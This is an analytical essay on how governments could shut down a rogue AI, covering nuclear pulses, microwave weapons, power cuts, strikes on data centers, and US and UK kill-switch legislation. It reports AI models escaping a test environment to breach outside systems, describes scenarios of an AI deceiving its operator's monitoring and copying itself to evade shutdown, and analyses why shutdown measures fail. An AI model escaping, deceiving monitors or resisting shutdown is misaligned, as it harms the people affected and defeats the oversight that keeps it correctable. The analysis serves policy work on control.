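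In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which moved the discussion from rogue AI to rival governments. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, and that it would disable the project first, using anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Because every country knows this, the threat might deter them all from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

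The strategy needs data centers that outsiders can find and damage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this will last. Today a leading AI project uses many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but future methods may need fewer. Security also has to stay within a narrow range. It must be good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the AI, yet poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project.

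Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such a regime as high, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They prefer an international agreement backed by what they call an "Off Switch", and rate both risks as low under that approach. The term refers to the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt dangerous AI work whenever they decided to, rather than to a single device. The ratings are the judgment of people who already favored a halt. Their point about stability is stronger because it follows from what the strategy requires.

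Sabotage is probably the most natural use for a microwave weapon in this debate. The target is a known building, its owner will not cooperate, and the attacker may only want a delay of some months. But a government that feared such an attack could shield its computers with metal. If shielding became common, attackers would have to use explosives or hacking instead.

### RAND's four conditions for a nuclear pulse

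Until late 2025, suggestions of using an electromagnetic pulse against AI were mostly a sentence or two long. Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, then examined the use of pulses from nuclear explosions in some detail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only the worst case, in which an AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looked for technical responses that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

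The three he examines are a nuclear pulse (HEMP), a shutdown of the internet, and the release of specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or take up the computing power it needs. For HEMP he relies mainly on the report by Savage and colleagues and concentrates on E1, the fast first part of the pulse. He concludes that HEMP could work only if four assumptions all hold.

The first is that the pulse would do enough damage. Vermeer calls this highly uncertain and sees no practical way to test it without setting off a real explosion. Buildings weaken the field, and large computing facilities may weaken it more than most. He cites a figure of 20 dB for a windowless building with metal siding, which reduces the field to a tenth of its strength.

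A rough comparison with Radasky's figures for short pulses supports this doubt. A field of 37,500 V/m, three-quarters of the usual benchmark for E1, would drop to 3,750 V/m inside such a building. That is above the roughly 2,000 V/m at which sensitive computers begin to crash, but below the 5,000 V/m at which lasting damage begins. A server's metal case would lower the field further, while long cables could bring in extra energy. Vermeer adds that the pulse might still stop the AI indirectly, by taking down the power grid.

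The second assumption is that there are enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the field on the ground, so covering more land takes more bombs. To produce the strongest fields, a bomb also has to explode less than about 100 km up (Starfish Prime was at 400 km). From that height the pulse reaches more than a million km², but most of that area gets less than half the peak field, and only about 100,000 km² gets more than three-quarters of the peak.

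Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at this level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The arithmetic is easy to check, since the area is about 8 million km²:

8,000,000 km² / 100,000 km² = 80 detonations

For the world, he takes a land area of 150 million km² and supposes, as an extreme example, that the pulse has to cover a tenth of it:

(150,000,000 km² × 0.1) / 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

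He read the area per explosion off a graph in the report by Savage and colleagues, so these are rough estimates, and the choice of a tenth is arbitrary. Data centers cluster in certain regions, and Vermeer assumes that the United States has, or could get, enough weapons for a short list of small targets. But an AI that had also spread to home and office computers could be almost anywhere people live. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one ionizes the air, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next pulse can form properly. A rogue AI could use that time to respond.

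The third assumption is that the attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people. Vermeer worries that an AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover while humans had no electricity, telephones or computers to fight it with. The fourth is that other nuclear powers would not strike back. From Moscow or Beijing, American warheads launched to explode overhead would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer thinks even partner countries might retaliate unless the United States had told them beforehand and they believed it.

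HEMP might be viable if all four conditions held. Vermeer says this may be "extremely unlikely", especially for a worldwide attack. For a particular site, he would rather cut the power to a group of data centers or a region, which does less damage and carries less risk of war.

The reasoning supports this cautious verdict. Any one of the four would be hard to establish in a crisis, and the first is practically impossible to establish in advance. Later in the paper, Vermeer keeps HEMP as an absolute last resort, especially against an AI with a robust presence in the physical world. That fits badly with his earlier warning that the attack could leave humanity worse off if the AI had sturdy robots of its own.

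He is not much more hopeful about the alternatives. The internet has too many redundant routes for one country to shut it down reliably, and a capable AI might find ways around the gaps. He thinks hunter programs are more likely to work, but they are speculative and could get out of control themselves. He therefore puts most weight on planning with other countries in advance and on preventing such an AI from arising.

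### Microwaves in passing

Vermeer mentions high-powered microwave attacks twice. In a footnote, he says he left them out, along with strikes on power or computing infrastructure, because a "cursory examination" suggested they would be hard to scale globally. In his conclusions, he lists them among the options future work might assess.

Vermeer's reason is sound for the question he asked, since a weapon that affects one site cannot stop an AI that is everywhere. But it does not show whether microwaves would work on one site, so it would be a mistake to cite the paper as a finding that they fail. He also set aside cutting the power to data centers because it is a local measure, yet he still recommends it where the target is known.

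Other mentions are even shorter. Barnett and colleagues include "EMP weapons to disable electronics in a wide area" in a short list of last resorts for further research, alongside shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using cyber weapons. They don't specify whether they mean nuclear weapons. *AI Takeover Failsafes* has a table entry for "high-altitude nuclear or non-nuclear EMP" and predicts mass casualties from the failure of hospitals, transport and water supplies. That prediction is reasonable for a nuclear pulse over a whole region, but the table doesn't separate this from a microwave beam aimed at one building, for which the prediction makes little sense.

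Published discussions of AI shutdown mostly mention microwaves only as one item in a list of methods. None of the sources above proposes a microwave kill switch with a target, a required effect and a reason to prefer it to other methods. An earlier, fuller proposal may exist in a forum discussion or a secret military study.

### The case for microwaves

The best case for microwaves can still be made, and Vermeer's four assumptions are a good place to start, because microwaves do better than a nuclear pulse on most of them.

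High-power microwaves do not require a nuclear weapon, so using them would be much less likely to look like the start of a nuclear war. Their effects stay local, so they would do far less harm to everyone else. A government could also find out in advance whether they work by exposing a rack of servers to them on a test range.

Unlike switches in chips or a broadcast signal, microwaves also need no help from the hardware's owner or manufacturer. This would matter if a data center's operator refused to shut down an AI, had lost control of the building's systems, or was working for a hostile government. It would also matter for the millions of AI chips already installed without a special off switch.

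### The replies

The limited area that makes microwaves tolerable also makes them weak against an AI that has copied itself. Suppose that copies are running at 20 sites and that each attack has a 95% chance of stopping its site, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or a little better than one in three. At 50 sites it falls to about 8%. A single surviving copy could spread again, and the attackers would first need to know about every site. Barnett and colleagues warn that tracing a rogue AI to the hardware it runs on could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

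*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack. This is hard to do, and until a government has identified the attacker, a microwave weapon is of no use because the government doesn't know what to aim at. A mistake could mean attacking an innocent company or another country.

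There is usually an easier way than microwaves to stop an AI that has not spread. Barnett and colleagues consider it technically fairly straightforward to shut down an AI that runs only in data centers. The operator can stop the machines, or someone can cut the electricity. Microwaves would be useful only in the few cases where the AI is still in a few known places, the operator can't or won't act, and nobody can cut the power in time, perhaps because the site has its own generators. Such cases are possible, but in most of them a government that could bring a microwave weapon close to a building on its own territory could also send in people to switch the machines off.

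Another reply is that the AI or its owner could prepare. *AI Takeover Failsafes* lists shielded computers, underground and underwater data centers, and computers in space as defenses against an electromagnetic pulse, and estimates that they will take 15 to 30 years to become a serious obstacle. That may be about right for a nuclear pulse over a whole continent, but it looks too long for microwaves used against a single site, because a metal enclosure around a computer room is ordinary technology that the owner could install for innocent reasons.

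Supporters of microwaves could answer that a last resort only has to work sometimes, and that a government facing a catastrophe would want every option it could get. This is their best reply, and it justifies some testing. It would justify relying on microwaves only if they could do something that a power cut could not. The one clear candidate is shutting down a data center in another country whose government refuses to turn it off. Such an attack would be sabotage against another state, with the risk of war that Barnett and Scher describe.

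## Summer and autumn 2026: who could order a shutdown

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic, another leading developer, then reviewed its own tests. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Anthropic found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies through an internet connection that a contractor should not have given them.

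Legislators now had a real case of AI models leaving their test environment and attacking another company's computers. No US law required a developer to be able to shut its models down. OpenAI's difficulty seems to have been noticing the escape in time rather than switching the models off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports the company's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

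### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. Lieu cited the breach as a reason for urgency, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The breach can't have prompted the bill, though, because the published draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

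The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. It applies only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

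Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut the system down completely. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version, and the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

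An order would require the secretary to determine that one of these incidents had occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

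The last item is very broad. AI agents often do things nobody intended. Read literally, the item would let the secretary act over fairly minor misbehavior, although the response has to be proportionate.

The bill is also narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office claims in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind this incident, but that is doubtful. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models got out, but the bill would still cover only systems that a company offers to others.

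The reporting deadline is also slow for an emergency. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the department. Under OpenAI's own procedure, as Axios describes it, staff must pause the activity if they can't identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from the system, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue from that system. The attorney general could also sue. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Officials could inspect a site to check compliance, but the bill gives them no power to switch the machines off themselves. A shutdown would therefore still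 depend on the company's cooperation, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes.

A company under an order would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that define it) and the records of what it did, because investigators would need both. Destroying the computers with a weapon could destroy that evidence, which is another reason to try an ordinary shutdown first.

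*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a shutdown power would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. It is reasonable to worry about a shutdown mechanism, because an intruder might misuse it and hospitals or utilities might depend on the AI. The bill addresses that dependence only by telling the department to consider it.

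The government had already found another way to restrict AI models. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Foreign governments noticed, and POLITICO cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. He did so a day before Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title.

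By late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills expire. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, which should help him reintroduce it if it fails.

### The British proposal

The Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel instead targeted data centers, proposing to add "last-resort powers" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other supporters, from Labour, the Conservatives, the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and the independents. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed the plan, according to Computer Weekly.

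The full clause appears in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the record of a Commons debate on June 16, five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The clause would allow regulations that let a government minister order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the AI had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

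Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises, turn off the systems or take "any other action necessary to control the risk". The minister would report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the measures or award compensation.

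On paper, this is a better emergency power than the American one. It doesn't depend on how much money an AI system earns, and it lets officials act when the operator won't. Its exercises, which the US bill doesn't require, would show whether a shutdown works before anyone needs it.

TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took the idea to the House of Lords in September. Sobel was planning a separate bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The government rejected the idea on September 11. According to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch'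 Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces the BBC's report, which adds that the proposal can still move through Parliament but is unlikely to become law.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about AI, agreed with the government on this point. He told the BBC that an off switch would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

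The government's reason is correct for a model running abroad, but it is a poor reason not to have a power over data centers in Britain, where a dangerous system might also run. That power would be worth having even if it couldn't stop every dangerous system. Stronger objections to the clause would be its cost or the harm of shutting down a building that also serves banks and hospitals.

On October 19 the UK government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what appears to be the same amendment as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections may give a government earlier warning, but they don't shut systems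 down.

### Why pulling the plug comes last

Both proposals are mainly about who may order a shutdown. The obvious way to carry out the order is to cut the electricity, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper dated October 28, concludes that US officials could not do this quickly within the law.

They describe six steps for stopping an AI system, from the mildest to the most drastic. The last column below adds a comparison with microwaves, which generously assumes that the weapon works on the building.

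| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail | Would microwaves get around this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough | No |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about | Only at known sites |
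| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control | Only at known sites |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Yes |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet companies | Many companies must act, and one missed connection is enough | Yes, if the machines stay off |
| 6. Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad | Yes for backup power, no for computers abroad |

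Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. A colocation data center, for example, rents space to many customers, and all of them would lose power along with the AI.

Colgan and colleagues base their case on a moderate emergency, since officials facing a catastrophe might ignore the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in rented space at a colocation data center. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. It also feeds the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

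The American bill would probably do little here. If the firm earned less than $500 million a year from the system, the department could not give it an order. The original developer might be large enough, but in this example it does not control the adapted model or the machines. The British clause would fit much better because the minister could order the data center to act.

Cutting the power might not shut the AI down. Officials may not know where it is running. Serving a model to users takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to notice. Backup power can also keep a data center running after the grid connection fails, and Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which it did.

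The law is the other obstacle. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the grid's rules never anticipated an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. If the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is a court order, but getting one could take long enough for the AI to copy itself somewhere else.

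An AI could make these failures more likely by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or attacking the systems that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the AI can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and act.

Their conclusion about electricity law is convincing, but a power cut under that law is not the only way to shut off a building's power. Once a court has ordered a shutdown, officers can enter the site with technicians and turn off the generators and batteries as well. This solves the problem of backup power without new technology. The delay before the order is harder to fix, but Congress could shorten it by passing a law written for this emergency.

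### Where a microwave attack would fall

Microwaves would come after the sixth step, cutting the electricity, and after sending officers into the building. A utility can restore electricity within minutes, while microwaves may destroy equipment. Sending in officers is slower than cutting the power but far more reliable than firing microwaves at the walls.

Microwaves do have one advantage over cutting the grid connection, because they act directly on the electronics, whether the electricity comes from the grid or a generator. If armed guards kept the police out of a data center with plenty of fuel, a microwave weapon could in principle stop the servers when cutting the grid connection could not. Explosives could also stop them, and so could waiting for the fuel to run out, if there were time.

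High-power microwaves would not speed up the slow parts of a shutdown. People would still have to find the AI, agree that it is out of control, and obtain legal authority to act against private property. Vermeer's RAND paper set microwaves aside as hard to scale globally, but these problems arise even at a single site. A government that lacks a quick legal way to disconnect a customer from the grid is unlikely to have a quicker way to authorize using a weapon on that customer's hardware.

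### Radio law and criminal law

The US Communications Act bans unauthorized transmissions and willful interference with licensed radio communications. The FCC applies the rules on jammers to state and local police as well as private citizens. A beam that disrupted only a server connected by cables might fall outside the ban on interference, because such a server is not a radio station. But it would still be an unauthorized transmission, and a beam strong enough to crash a computer would probably disturb nearby phones and other radios. The armed forces can test microwave weapons because they operate under separate federal rules for government transmitters.

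Criminal law protects computers from deliberate damage. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally damage a computer by transmitting "a program, information, code, or command". A microwave pulse carries no message, so a defense lawyer could argue that these words do not cover it. Winning that argument would help the defendant very little, because destroying someone else's property is a crime in every state, and prosecutors could bring much more serious charges if a hospital lost its computers and a patient died. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is easier to apply because it covers any unauthorized act in relation to a computer by someone who knows the act is unauthorized and intends to impair the computer's operation.

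No private person may lawfully use microwaves against a data center, even if they sincerely believe the AI inside is dangerous. Courts accept necessity as a defense only in very narrow circumstances, typically when the danger is immediate and there is no lawful alternative, and a person who fears an AI system can warn its operator or the authorities. Even the owner of the servers, who may lawfully destroy them, would need permission to transmit and would have no reason to use microwaves instead of the power switch.

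### The armed forces at home

A US president who wanted to use a military microwave weapon inside the country would have to comply with the Posse Comitatus Act, which prohibits using the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress allows it. The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, lets the president send troops against rebellions and against violence that prevents the enforcement of the law. Congress wrote it with people in mind, and nobody has tested whether it covers a computer program running on rented servers.

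The president might argue that stopping a rogue AI is national defense rather than law enforcement. That argument would be stronger if the AI were attacking the power grid than if it were only refusing to shut down. But courts do not accept every claim of emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, even though he considered steel essential to the war.

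Congress has already solved a similar problem for drones. A federal statute lets the Pentagon disable drones that threaten certain military facilities and assets, despite criminal laws that would otherwise protect the aircraft. That exemption does not extend to data centers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not create one for them, since its orders would go to companies.

The British clause comes closer to permitting microwaves, because a minister's lawyers might interpret "any other action" broadly. But it would be hard to show that microwaves were necessary when the same sentence already lets officials close the building and turn off the systems.

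### Strikes on data centers abroad

In September 2026, the idea of using force against another country's AI made the news. Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published a report called *Superpowers and AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes wants the United States to prepare in case China develops AGI first, with options up to and including military strikes on Chinese data centers.

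Stokes's report also considers sabotage, either by people who get inside or by cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The headline partly blurs the difference between preparing an option and recommending its use. Still, the report moves the idea of sabotaging a rival's AI closer to military planning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had presented the idea mainly as deterrence.

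Wilkins scorns the proposal and objects that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable when scientists still dispute whether it is possible. But a government may prepare for something that is merely likely, so the danger of war is a stronger objection. China has nuclear weapons, and American data centers are as easy to find as Chinese ones. A strike might also gain only months if the model's files survived elsewhere, and it could greatly harm people who depended on the same buildings for ordinary services.

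International law also forbids it. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force against another state except with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defense against an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to act when an attack is clearly imminent. Building a powerful AI is not an armed attack, and what a rival might do with one in a few years is far from imminent.

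Using microwaves instead of bombs would not avoid the prohibition. Lawyers usually judge unconventional attacks by their scale and effects, so burning out a hall of servers would very likely count as force even without an explosion. If the machines only crashed and restarted, the case would be less clear, but the attack would probably still violate the other country's sovereignty. Laboratory tests on computers suggest that an attacker can't choose between these outcomes with much confidence, so the attacker can't know in advance how serious the legal breach will be.

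Military planners would also be less certain of the effects of microwaves than of bombs. Wilkins quotes the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and planners know a great deal about what bombs do to buildings. Sparing the people inside would be a good reason to choose microwaves, since the laws of war require attackers to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but that benefit is smaller if the servers also store a hospital's records.

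The case for self-defense would be stronger if a rogue AI were already attacking from abroad, particularly if it were killing people. The country hosting its computers might also be a victim. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim a right to use force in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory. Others reject this claim, and both sides developed their positions for armed groups rather than software. If the host government consented, most of the legal problem would disappear, but that government could then send its own police to shut the machines down.

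## Since 2025: what it would take to reach AI hardware

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project think tank, calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers that can run AI. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the strikes disrupted services to banks and payment platforms, and another attack a month later damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai.

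Iran wanted to punish American companies and threaten them with more, so almost any damage served its purpose. A government trying to stop a rogue AI would have a harder job, because the AI might survive on machines the attack missed. To use microwaves, the government would have to know which machines run the AI, have lawful access to the site and get enough energy through the building to reach them. It would then have to affect all the machines, confirm that they are off, and keep the AI from restarting from a copy elsewhere.

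The plan fails if any of these six conditions fails. Suppose a planner gives each one an 80% chance of holding, provided that the ones before it held. The chance that all six hold is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. The 80% is only an illustration, and for some of the conditions it is generous.

### Finding the machines and getting to them

The Modern War Institute counts more than 10,000 data centers worldwide, and an AI that has broken into other people's computers might not be running in any of them.

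Governments could already do much to narrow the search. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips or inspecting data centers regularly. They give their lowest readiness grade to building location tracking into the chips and to monitoring or restricting home computers.

A register of chips shows where an AI could run, but officials need to know where it is running. The developer or a cloud provider may have records showing this. Barnett and colleagues also suggest tracing an AI's internet address to the hardware, which works only if the address belongs to the computer running the AI rather than one relaying its traffic. Even well-behaved commercial models run in several places at once, and Vox notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centers.

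If the list of sites is incomplete, the AI's activity will continue after the attack. The AI could also hide by stopping its activity for a few weeks, and officials might then believe they had succeeded.

Lawful access in the United States would probably mean a court order. Microwaves would add practical demands, because someone has to clear people out of the beam, warn the neighbors and keep aircraft away. Failure at this stage would show up as delay. That is easy to notice, but it can ruin the plan, because an AI model is quick to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

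8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. Few judges work that fast, and preparing a microwave weapon would probably take longer than the judge.

### Getting enough energy past the building

*Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives rules of thumb for how much ordinary buildings weaken the fast part of a nuclear pulse. The first five rows of the table below list these, and the last row shows the shielding the guidelines recommend for the most critical facilities. The right-hand column assumes an outside field of 50,000 V/m, the usual benchmark for a nuclear pulse.

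| Barrier | Shielding | Field inside |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0 dB | 50,000 V/m |
| Masonry | 5 dB | About 28,000 V/m |
| Concrete, no windows | 10 dB | About 16,000 V/m |
| Metal siding, no windows | 20 dB | 5,000 V/m |
| All metal, no windows | 30 dB | About 1,600 V/m |
| Shielding to the military standard | 80 dB | 5 V/m |

Shielding of 20 dB leaves 50,000 / 10 = 5,000 V/m, and 80 dB leaves 50,000 / 10,000 = 5 V/m.

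Manufacturers test ordinary equipment in fields of a few volts per meter, typically 3 V/m for homes and offices and 10 V/m for factories. Even with the full benchmark pulse outside, a server behind 80 dB of shielding would be exposed to only about 5 V/m. Behind 20 dB, the field would be about 5,000 V/m, which is roughly where short pulses begin to do lasting damage to exposed computers, though the server's own case and rack would weaken it further. Producing the same field behind 80 dB of shielding as behind 20 dB would take a million times the power.

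The example shows how much shielding matters, but a planner could not use the table to predict the result of a microwave attack. The rules of thumb describe the nuclear pulse, which carries most of its energy at frequencies below microwaves, and how well a shield works depends on the frequency and the quality of its seams.

The shielding of most commercial data centers is not public. Two analysts from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, write in The Hill's *Congress should stop researching data center threats and start protecting them* that nobody knows how many are hardened and that reports suggest most are not. That is plausible, since no US rule requires commercial operators to harden them. But the article also claims that a pulse or directed beam would wipe out all unprotected electronics in its path, which goes well beyond what the tests on computers found. Even a data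 center without special protection may have a good deal of metal in its walls for weatherproofing, which could provide some shielding.

A government could reduce this uncertainty by measuring how much shielding an existing building happens to provide. CISA points to a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that describes simple tests for this. But someone has to be inside the building to take the measurement, so the owner has to cooperate. An owner who lets officials do that in an emergency would presumably also let them turn off the AI. Officials could instead measure the large data centers in advance, but an owner who later turned hostile could add shielding without telling them.

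If too little energy gets through, the servers keep working. The weapon's crew outside would have trouble telling this apart from a brief crash and restart.

### Stopping every machine and keeping it off

Developers train the largest models on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the Modern War Institute. If a pulse permanently stopped 99.9% of them, more than 100 would still work. That would interrupt the training run, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The remaining chips could probably run at least one copy of most large models.

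The sites are becoming very large. A planned campus in rural Utah would cover 40,000 acres (about 160 km²), equal to a square almost 13 km on each side. Servers would fill only part of it, but a weapon with local effects would still have to disable the buildings one after another while the AI's software moved its work to the rest.

Data center engineers expect equipment to fail and plan for it. The American Security Project describes a fully fault-tolerant design, which duplicates the whole system, including the power, cooling and AI hardware. Most operators can't afford so much idle equipment, and the think tank says demand for computing power exceeds supply. But a rogue AI that controlled the scheduling software could displace other customers' work to free up hardware for itself.

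Partial failure would be hard to see from outside. A rack of AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so a hall that uses 100 megawatts has at most about 1,000 racks. If three survive, they draw

3 × 0.1 MW = 0.3 MW

which is 0.3% of the original load and could easily disappear among the lights, pumps and fans. A utility's meter would not show it at all if the survivors ran on the site's own generators. Silence on the network is weak evidence too, since the attack may have knocked out the network equipment and left the servers running.

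The reliable check is for people to go in, look at every rack and disconnect it, which they might have done at the start instead of using microwaves. One possible reason to use microwaves first is to keep the servers crashing while a team forces its way in. But the beam would have to stop before the team entered its path, and the machines could then restart automatically within minutes, so the team would have only that long to disconnect them.

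Owners and their staff would also try to undo the damage. Defense One (2022) quotes Homeland Security guidance that owners who can tolerate an outage may choose lighter protection and rely on restarting the system or repairing it with spare parts. Technicians who had not heard about the rogue AI would follow this normally sensible advice and turn it back on.

Even a perfect attack on one site would leave copies of the AI's files intact elsewhere. The American Security Project wants important systems spread over several data centers, some hundreds of miles apart, so that they survive a regional disaster. An AI installed that way would also survive a microwave attack on one site. The attack's failure might go unnoticed for weeks or months, until someone found the same AI running on different machines.

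Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online banks and freelance work sites check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent computers or earn money. They also suggest finding and fixing software flaws before an AI can use them to spread. None of these measures involves microwaves, and a government would need them after any kind of shutdown.

### Cutting the power instead

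The central objection to a microwave switch is that anyone who can get a microwave source close to a data center can usually cut its power. A power cut stops every machine that depends on that power, however thick the walls are. Officials can also turn the electricity back on if the AI turns out to be harmless or they have the wrong building.

| | Cutting all power on the site | Microwaves from outside |
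|---|---|---|
| Machines that stop | All that depend on that power | An unknown share |
| How people confirm it | Check the switches and the racks | Go in and check the racks |
| How people undo it | Restore the power | Restart the crashed machines and replace the damaged ones |
| What it requires | Control of the grid connection, generators and batteries | A weapon, a clear path and weak enough shielding |
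| Who else suffers | Other customers in the building | Other customers, and anyone nearby with exposed electronics |

The objection has a weakness, because a microwave source could be close to the hardware but still outside the fence, while the generators and batteries are normally inside it. Waiting for the fuel to run out may also take too long, since an AI that is attacking hospitals could do a lot of harm in a month. CISA advises owners to keep a week of fuel for the lowest of its four levels of protection and 30 days of fuel for the third.

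The planned campus in Utah would have its own natural gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station, so disconnecting it from the public grid might achieve little. If a hostile operator also had armed guards at the gate, such a site would be the strongest remaining argument for using microwaves.

That case is narrow. The government would have to know that the AI was only on that site, and it would have to be too rushed to order the gas company to stop deliveries and wait. The servers would also have to be poorly shielded, but an operator that has prepared for a siege and bought its own power station seems more likely than most to have shielded them well.

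Soldiers or armed police could also take the site by force, but people might die. A microwave attack might avoid those deaths, but in most scenarios it would only delay the confrontation, because someone would still have to enter a guarded site afterwards to disconnect the surviving machines.

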